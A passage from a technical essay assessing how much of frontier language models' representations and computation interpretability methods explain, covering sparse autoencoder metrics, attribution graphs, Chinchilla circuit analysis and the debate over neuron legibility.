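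Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error in the remaining directions by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% on the other models they tested. It had a much larger effect on which features looked important. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points had used different features to represent the dominant direction, and in GPT-2 about 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another. With the direction removed, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred across runs in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, the share of features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. Two teams could therefore report the same variance explained for the same layer even if about half of the features in their dictionaries differed.

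### Loss after substituting reconstructions

Variance explained treats all variation alike, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers therefore also insert $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$ while the model is running, and measure how much worse it predicts text. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many papers then compare the damage with that from setting the whole activation to zero:

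$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{sub}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

The 98.2% for GPT-4 is a score of this kind. Gao and colleagues give it in a footnote "for completeness" and explain that they don't trust it because a model with zeros in its residual stream predicts so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks excellent by comparison. For example, if a model's normal loss were 2.0 and zeroing raised it to 12.0, a score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of 2.18. That increase of 0.18 is tiny compared with the 10-point increase from zeroing, but it may be large compared with what developers gain from years of extra training compute.

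Reporting the plain difference $L_{\text{sub}} - L_{\text{normal}}$ avoids the bad baseline, but the result is still an average over tokens. If the reconstruction loses all of the model's information about a subject that comes up once in a million tokens, the average will hardly change. This is a problem for safety work, which is often about rare subjects.

A stricter version of the test uses only the parts that somebody can explain. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues replaced the actual strength of every feature with a prediction from a simple automatic explanation, which could describe only patterns of tokens. They then decoded these predicted strengths and ran the rest of the model. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a table of which token tends to follow which, but the substitution lost most of what the autoencoder had reconstructed. Richer explanations would presumably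 do better. Because uninterpretable features don't improve the score, this test comes closer than the ordinary measures to what the coverage reading requires. The same figure for a frontier model would be very useful.

### Compute-equivalent loss

Gao and colleagues prefer to express the damage in training compute. They ask how much compute a developer would need to train an ordinary model that predicts text as well as the studied model does with reconstructions inserted. The conversion relies on the scaling law for the studied model's family, which typically has the form

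$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The second term is the reducible loss. If inserting the reconstructions multiplies the reducible loss by $r$, the equivalent compute $C'$ satisfies

$$a\,C'^{-\alpha} = r\,a\,C^{-\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C} = r^{-1/\alpha}$$

As an illustration, take $\alpha = 0.05$ and a 12% rise in reducible loss. Then $C'/C = 1.12^{-20} \approx 0.10$, so the 12% rise is equivalent to losing about 90% of the training compute. The exponent is an assumption, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

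| Rise in reducible loss | Compute left if α = 0.05 | Compute left if α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 91% |
| 5% | 38% | 61% |
| 12% | 10% | 32% |
| 26% | 1% | 10% |

When the autoencoder's reconstructions replace GPT-4's activations, the model's loss rises to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, according to OpenAI's paper, or "roughly 10x less compute", according to its post. Bushnaq's estimate for the best autoencoders of 2024 is in the same range, at a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. This doesn't mean that the autoencoder explains 10% of GPT-4. If the exponent relating GPT-4's reducible loss to compute were 0.05, a tenfold reduction in compute would raise that loss by only 12%.

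The measure looks harsh because the last few percent of improvement in loss take so much training compute. I think this harshness is appropriate for a frontier model, since those last few percent separate it from its predecessors. The measure is lenient in other ways. OpenAI replaced the activations at only one layer, whereas replacing them at every layer could let errors build up. The 64-token passages also gave GPT-4 little opportunity to use long-range information, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that passages this short may not show its most interesting behaviour. Outsiders can't calculate the figure for a closed model without its scaling law, so it is reported less often than it should be.

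### The share of known concepts that have a feature

Researchers can also draw up a list of things the model demonstrably knows and count how many of them have a feature. Templeton and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. They took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token.
3. Sonnet wrote a description of what each of these features fires on, working from example passages.
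4. A person judged whether any description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" would not count for Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

This kind of count can understate or overstate how much the dictionary captures. Several broader features can together pick out a concept that has no feature of its own, so a missing feature doesn't mean missing information. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. The count can be too high because people can only list concepts they have thought of, which tend to be ones with names, and the denominator therefore omits whatever the model represents that has no human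 name. A larger dictionary can also add features without adding concepts. The single San Francisco feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

Gao and colleagues built a version that is easier to run, using 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task they found the single feature that best predicted the answer, then averaged the prediction loss over all tasks. Larger dictionaries generally did better on GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues say the measure is noisy and depends on people already knowing which features a model ought to have.

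### The frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues also found a pattern in which concepts were missing. They took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), chose ones that a single word could express, and counted how often each word appeared in text like the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features:

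$$f_{50\%} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

For the largest dictionary, which has 12 million live features, the cut-off is about one mention per 12 million tokens. The authors speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a collection is roughly $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary fills up with the most common concepts first, its cut-off should be inversely proportional to its size.

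A concept that appears once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features, some 80 times as many as Anthropic had. If the necessary training data grows in proportion to the number of features, as Templeton and colleagues expect, compute grows with the square of the number of features, so an 80-fold increase would take about 6,400 times as much compute. If data grows at the slower rate OpenAI measured on GPT-4, the factor is about 1,400. Both figures are for a single layer, which helps explain why Templeton and colleagues think that finding every feature in every layer would take more compute than training Sonnet did. They also say that they have no estimate of how many features there are and don't know how they would tell that they had found them all. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

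The rule rests on nameable, single-word concepts in three dictionaries for one layer of one model. The autoencoders' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the experiment could not show whether the rule depends on how often Sonnet had met a concept or how often the autoencoder had. If the autoencoder's data matters, a team concerned with dangerous pathogens, for example, could train it on more text about them and obtain the relevant features with a much smaller dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, offers some support for this, reporting that specialised sampling improves access to rare concepts. However, specialised sampling only helps people who already know which concepts they are looking for.

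### Why the NLA figures are not comparable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the same formula to compute variance explained for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Their NLAs score around 0.3–0.4 after the warm start on summaries and reach 0.6–0.8 by the end of training. Comparing these scores with Sonnet's 65% does not necessarily show that descriptions in English now capture as much as millions of features do, or more.

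The numbers don't support that, and not only because they come from different models and text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, so each token counts equally and the description doesn't have to convey the activation's length. The Sonnet autoencoders had to reproduce the length too. The NLAs with these scores also read a layer two thirds of the way through the model, while the Sonnet autoencoders read the middle layer.

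The two methods also have very different bottlenecks. A sparse autoencoder has a few hundred active features, each with a precise strength, and its decoder can only add up fixed directions. An NLA has up to about 500 tokens of text, and its reconstructor is a large part of a language model. Given a description of a rhyming couplet about a hungry rabbit, the reconstructor can fill in many details the description omits. The score therefore depends partly on what the reconstructor learned in training.

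A higher score doesn't reliably mean a more useful NLA either. The NLA for Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout training than those for the two Haiku models, but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find. Differences between the models make this result hard to interpret. More worryingly, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which an NLA started out producing implausible claims and still ended training at 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard one. Evidently, a text can contain enough to pick out the right activation without being a good account of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this objection in its title.

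### The unexplained remainder

The floor in OpenAI's scaling law suggested that autoencoders miss something besides rare features that bigger dictionaries would eventually learn. Gao and colleagues guessed that some of the activation might be unstructured noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied these errors directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

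A linear map fitted to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activation predicted about half of the error vector on activations it had not seen. A similar map predicted over 90% of the variation in the error's size. The shares varied a lot between autoencoders, from 15% to 72% for the vector. Autoencoders with larger dictionaries also mostly failed on the same tokens as those with smaller ones. So the errors have structure, and the autoencoders seem to be missing whole regions of activation space.

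The error that the linear map cannot predict is more of a problem. In the middle layers, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, and only the linear part shrank. Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. The nonlinear error also can't be harmless noise, because it damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

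A slower, more careful search for the best feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of autoencoders on earlier components of the model predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and up to about 10% of the total error.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has reduced the undescribed part of a model's activity but not eliminated it. Training on one domain helps, and so does separating out the dominant direction. But with 64 active features, Delisle and Tan's standard autoencoders still missed 12–33% of the variance outside that direction, and their remedy made a large difference on only one model. Other researchers have questioned the assumption that a concept is a single direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe dictionaries whose units are subspaces or curved surfaces, dictionaries with features nested at several scales, and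 encoders that solve for feature strengths more accurately on each input. They advise researchers to report reconstruction, recovery of known features and preserved behaviour separately, because improving one may not improve the others. In one synthetic experiment they cite, with 128 known features, an autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 active features and 23.4% when it kept 50.

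*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the literature uses "dark matter" for three different quantities: unexplained variance in activations, the share of paths through an attribution graph that run through error terms, and the share of prompts on which judges found an explanation inadequate. A figure of 35% for one cannot be compared with 35% for another, so anyone quoting a figure should check which quantity it measures.

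### What "most" could mean

In ordinary English "most" means more than half. Applied to the published figures for frontier-size models, that threshold gives different verdicts depending on the measure:

| Measure | Published figure | More than half? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, sparse autoencoder | At least 65% (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Yes | One layer, and it counts unreadable features |
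| Variance explained, NLA | 60–80% (three Claude models) | Yes | One layer, and the text may be wrong |
| Loss recovered | 98.2% (GPT-4) | Yes | Nearly any reconstruction passes |
| Compute-equivalent loss | 10% (GPT-4) | No | One layer, short passages |
| Known concepts with a feature | About 60% of London boroughs (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Yes, for this list | Rarer concepts mostly fail |

A threshold of half is also stricter in some rows than in others. Explaining half of the variance leaves a great deal out, whereas keeping half of the compute would allow the reducible loss to rise by at most about 3.5%, if the exponent is again 0.05. For concepts, the result depends on whether each concept counts once or is weighted by how often it comes up. A dictionary that holds only common concepts could cover most of the mentions in ordinary text but only a tiny minority of the concepts.

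Even if 99% of a model's activity is described, the remaining 1% could include the one thing someone worried about safety needs to know. That is a good reason to also want a list of specific concepts, chosen in advance and including rare ones. The overall percentage is still useful, because without it nobody can tell how much the search might have missed.

The coverage reading requires describing most of what a frontier model represents, so passing at one layer isn't enough. A reasonable bar would be to keep at least half of the equivalent compute after inserting reconstructions at every layer at once, using only features whose explanations have passed a test. No published result for a frontier-size model comes close to that. The GPT-4 autoencoder fell well short of half at a single layer, even with its unreadable features included.

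## Measuring how much of a model's computation is explained

Even if an autoencoder met that standard and described most of what a frontier model represents, people would still not know how the model gets from its input to its output. When a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a dictionary of features might show that features for Texas and for capitals are active. But the model might not have used them, since it could have memorised the whole sentence.

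The same gap appears in single neurons. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John, so a reader would learn something about the neuron's inputs but not how it affects the model's output.

Explaining computation therefore means finding circuits: which components matter for a behaviour, what each passes on, and which others use it.

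### Chinchilla and the multiple-choice letters

Until 2023, researchers had mostly found circuits in small models, such as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from the year before with 70 billion parameters. (It was no longer at the frontier, since GPT-4 had been out for four months.)

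"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. To respond correctly, a model that knows the right answer must also find the letter next to it. Chinchilla chose the correct letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, so researchers could not have studied this skill in the smaller model.

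The work had four steps:

1. The residual stream is a sum, so once its overall scale is fixed, the score of each letter is a sum of contributions from Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. The researchers averaged these contributions over 128 questions. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter.
2. They then used activation patching. They ran the model on one question, replaced a component's activation with the one from a question with a different answer, and checked how far the output moved towards that answer. Replacing all 45 at once recovered most of the model's accuracy.
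3. They looked at which tokens each head attends to. The most interesting group, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.
4. They tried to work out how these heads recognise the right label. A head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier one. The researchers could reduce both to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list".

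The guess was only partly right. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both a general representation of list position and something specific to the usual letters. The researchers wrote pseudocode for a correct letter head but warned that its variable names are accurate only to a first approximation. They also couldn't satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

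Lieberum and colleagues showed that the techniques for locating components work on Chinchilla, a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2. This clearly counts as reaching frontier scale if the techniques only have to run on a model that large. But the researchers explained only the last stage of one narrow skill, answering multiple-choice questions, on six topics they chose because Chinchilla did well on them. They deliberately left out how the model determines which answer is true, and traced only part of what feeds into the correct letter heads. They call the rest of the circuit undiscovered and the manual work very labour-intensive.

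### How an attribution graph works

Chinchilla's heads and MLP blocks are large components that do many unrelated things in other contexts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses features as the units instead. It draws an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight production model. Haiku therefore counts as a frontier model only if production use is enough to qualify.

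The method works as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder on the model. With $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, its features $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ and its estimate $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ of that layer's MLP output are:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

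JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises errors as well as the number and strength of active features. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features across all layers.

2. Put these estimates in place of the MLP outputs. The result is the replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.
3. For one prompt, add back whatever the estimates got wrong, as "error nodes", and hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they took in the original model. The output now matches the original exactly, but only because the researchers have inserted the missing part by hand.
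4. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. With attention held fixed, features affect each other linearly, so the edge from $s$ to $t$ is the strength of $s$ times a weight, and the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

5. Prune it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
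6. Read what is left. People label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".
7. Test the story on the original model, by suppressing or boosting a group of features and checking whether the others, and the output, change as the graph predicts.

On the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones and made Haiku name other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step matters, and a list of active features could not have provided it.

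### How much a graph explains

Running the replacement model without error nodes is the hardest test, since a mistake at any point can change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues report that it predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. They sampled these prompts at random from those the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" tokens, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. They also ran this test on a small 18-layer research model. Haiku's transcoder had a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model, so there is no reason to assume that Haiku's replacement would match as often.

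Softer measures ask how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Let $N$ be the matrix of edge strengths without their signs, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The influence along paths of every length is then

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from errors. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on important nodes. One example graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Compounding errors would produce about this gap. If each step loses 20% to errors, a path of 2.3 steps, the average length in another example, keeps $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of the influence.

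Pruning lowers completeness more. In a graph for an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55, the default setting, and to 0.58 with 27. A person can follow a graph of 27 nodes, but it leaves out a good part of the computation.

None of these scores measure whether a researcher understood anything. The only estimate of that is an informal one by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the successful cases they published "undoubtedly a biased sample" and say that even in these they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One of their best-known findings is that Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. They found features for the planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and can't say whether Haiku didn't plan in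 the others or the transcoder missed the features.

Each graph also takes time to understand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to work out the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

### What the graphs leave out

The biggest omission is attention. Holding attention patterns fixed simplifies the arithmetic, but the graph then can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In the Chinchilla study, which used nearly the same task, attention heads made up 32 of the 45 main components. That study's older, cruder techniques explained more of the letter-picking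 step than the graph did. Further manual work on Haiku found three "correct answer" features, but Ameisen and colleagues say their account of how these steer attention involves significant conjecture.

Error nodes can also hide the part of a computation that researchers want to explain. In one test, a prompt asked for malware in scrambled text with odd capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They think error nodes dominated because the prompt was so unlike the text used to train the transcoder. This is a problem for a safety tool, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

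A graph of active features also omits features whose inactivity can explain the model's output. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, which the graph doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works if the researcher already suspects what to compare.

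### The same circuit in plain neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the Dallas case on Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder. They traced influence between MLP neurons and again found small groups that represented intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these groups changed the model's answer. The basic finding therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's model or on the features a transcoder learns.

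They also measured how few neurons a circuit needs. The task was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

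where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all neurons averaged. About 200 neurons brought this score close to 1. Averaging those 200 and leaving the rest alone removed nearly all of the preference for the right verb. (The name "faithfulness" is a little generous here. A high score shows that these neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, and they could do so even if nobody had any idea what they mean.)

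Earlier work made neurons look worse than learned features partly because it measured MLP blocks after their neurons' contributions had been mixed together. Measuring the neurons directly made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders and needed one backward pass instead of ten. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on their own measures, but they used a different attribution method, and Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders. It is still unclear which units are best, though neurons have the practical advantages of needing no extra training and leaving no reconstruction error.

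### The case that neurons are already legible

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can read most of a network's neurons directly.

Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model in which Cammarata, Olah and others had found their famous examples of neurons with unrelated functions. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, the neuron that fired on both cats and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape that they share. Another example, from 2019, seemed to show several dog neurons storing a car feature that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

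Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements from later years, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This held for versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas the theory of superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated things together.

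For language models, the main evidence is the preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which sorted neuron poles into three groups:

| Result of the audit | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixing as "recursive generalization". A neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron's inputs unrelated. The essay reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3.

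An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the test all changed between that figure and the 90%, so the increase doesn't measure how much more readable models became or how much the tools improved. The 2023 project scored automatically written explanations by how well they predicted a neuron's activations, which is harder than judging that one side of a neuron has a main function.

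The 90% also depends on what the auditor counts. Cammarata notes in a footnote that including weaker activations adds more related jobs, and that the total changes with what one views as a single thing. The choice of tool can also affect the result. One tool flagged a "Titanic" neuron for unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In smaller sets examined more closely, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% for strong activations. He treats any such score as a rough guide, and includes one because early readers felt lost without it.

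### Testing the neuron claim

A more careful companion paper by Tigges and colleagues followed in November. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is neither the audited model nor Kimi K3. The researchers sorted each neuron's activity into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers acknowledge that some neurons do mix unrelated functions.

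One of its tests comes closer to measuring computation than counting labels does. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions. They then had a second model guess the neuron's activation on each token from its description, and fed those guesses back into the first model. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. New text written using the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

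All of this works best when a neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little, because removing the weakest 92.2% in the model's expert layers raised its loss by 2.9%. Whether that rise is small is debatable. If loss falls with training compute at an exponent of 0.05, it would be equivalent to losing at least 43% of the compute. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept respond to several, each in a mostly separate range of activation strengths. So a neuron could have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and other meanings when it fires weakly.

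inneratom-ai raises a different problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, so a neuron may look selective because the router has already sorted its inputs. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a generic clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to the Goodfire model, where routing depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai hasn't run the check there. The group has promised a labelling study of the 90% claim but had not published it by late November.

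More senior critics objected to the conclusion rather than the measurements. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

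### Whether labelling every part explains the whole

Even if every neuron had a correct description, we would still have at least three reasons to doubt that anyone understood the model.

A neuron inventory omits attention. For Chinchilla's choice of letter, it would have said nothing about most of the components that mattered.

A model also uses many parts at once. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on a single token, so a full account with one line per neuron would run to thousands of pages. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons for verb agreement, but they were answering a much narrower question. They tested only what tips the model from "is" to "are", and held everything else at its average for similar sentences.

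Labels can also be wrong in ways that only the wider circuit reveals. Addition is the best-studied case, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. Features on the second path act as a lookup table, firing when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues first judged such a feature from example texts alone and thought it detected sums ending in 5. They corrected the label after testing the feature on all 10,000 sums. No such complete test exists for refusals or flattery, and they ask how much worse their labels must be there.

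Defenders of neurons can fairly reply that they do study connections. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's modes by its place in circuits, and Shone and Dunlap traced how facts pass through several groups of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Good labels are valuable because they make circuits much easier to read, but they can't support a claim about what percentage of a model's computation is explained.

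Small gaps also add up when an explanation needs many parts. If someone understands 90% of a model's components, and each is equally likely to be among the gaps, the chance of understanding all 45 in a circuit the size of Chinchilla's is $0.9^{45}$, or about 1%. If they understand 97%, the chance is about 25%. These figures are pessimistic because real explanations can hold despite a few minor gaps, but they show why understanding 90% of components could leave most behaviours only partly explained.

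### Choosing the parts at random

Researchers who can choose which behaviours to explain will naturally publish the explanations that work. This is fine when the cases are presented as existence proofs, as Lindsey and colleagues present theirs, because one good case is enough to show that a mechanism occurs. But even a hundred good cases don't show that the method explains most of a model if nobody knows how many attempts failed.

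A claim to have explained most of a model's computation should rest on a random sample. The researcher defines the population, such as every neuron or every token in a month of real use, and decides what will count as explained before drawing the sample. Every item drawn counts toward the total, including those the researcher gave up on. If 300 random neurons all pass, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of neurons would fail, since the upper limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ passes. If the population is tokens, the easy ones should be reported separately, because predictions such as "York" after "New" would otherwise inflate the score.

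The main published figures meet this standard to very different degrees:

| Figure | What it counts | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of positive direct effect (Chinchilla) | Contributions from 45 components | Random questions, from six topics that suited the model |
| 50% match (18-layer model) | Next tokens that the replacement model reproduces | At random, after removing errors and easy tokens |
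| About 25% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Prompts that gave satisfying insight | By the researchers, with success judged informally |
| About 90% (Qwen3-32B) | Neuron poles with one main job | In a preliminary audit, with thresholds that affect the result |

The 50% match comes closest to meeting the standard for sampling, but it measures only whether the replacement gives the same output, not whether anyone understands how the model produces it. The 25% figure is the nearest to a measure of understanding for a commercial model, and it falls short of "most" even on prompts that the researchers picked themselves.

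A proper sample would be laborious but feasible. At three hours per graph, 400 random prompts would take 1,200 hours, or between seven and eight months of one person's work. That would be enough to estimate a rate near 25% to within about 4 percentage points. Each graph covers only one output token, so explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 3,000 hours at the same pace, and probably more, since graphs grow with the length of the prompt.

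Automation is the obvious solution, and Lieberum and colleagues called for it in 2023. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones, and they had no automated method good enough to replace grouping features into supernodes by hand. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe individual neurons, and their results suggest that this task no longer needs much human labour. Nobody has published a comparable result for whole circuits in a frontier model on randomly chosen prompts.

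## Testing whether the explanations are true of the model

Automation could also mass-produce wrong explanations. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled an addition feature and noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every possible sum. Nobody can run such a complete check on deception or refusal features.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, not how plausible it sounds. A method can run on a frontier model and reconstruct most of its activations without giving faithful explanations, because neither involves checking the explanations. Researchers have to check them separately, and the check that takes the least work is to see whether a label fits all of a feature's activations or only the strongest.

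### Weak activations

Researchers usually name a feature after the passages on which it fires most strongly, and those can be a small minority of the passages that activate it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay written soon after the Sonnet results came out, raises this objection to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The essay estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. The text at a typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge.

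The 10% figure gives every activation equal weight, however weak. One reply to the essay suggested weighting activations by strength, because removing weak ones does less damage to a model's predictions. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens. In 80 cases the text is about the bridge, and the average strength is 6. In the other 920 the text is about something else, and the average strength is 0.3. The label then fits 8% of the activations but 63% of the total strength.

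Which figure matters depends on the use. For steering, the label only has to match strong activations, and the Golden Gate demonstration tested only those, since it set the feature to ten times its maximum. A detector that flags any activation of a "code error" feature will give many false alarms, but a high threshold will make it miss some errors. An explanation of the model's computation has to include the weak activations, because later layers may use them for something the label doesn't describe.

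Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. The support is moderate if the label predicts when the feature fires on unseen text, and stronger if it also passes tests with hard negatives, similar passages that should not activate the feature. For the bridge feature, these could include passages about other suspension bridges or San Francisco.

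### Changing the feature

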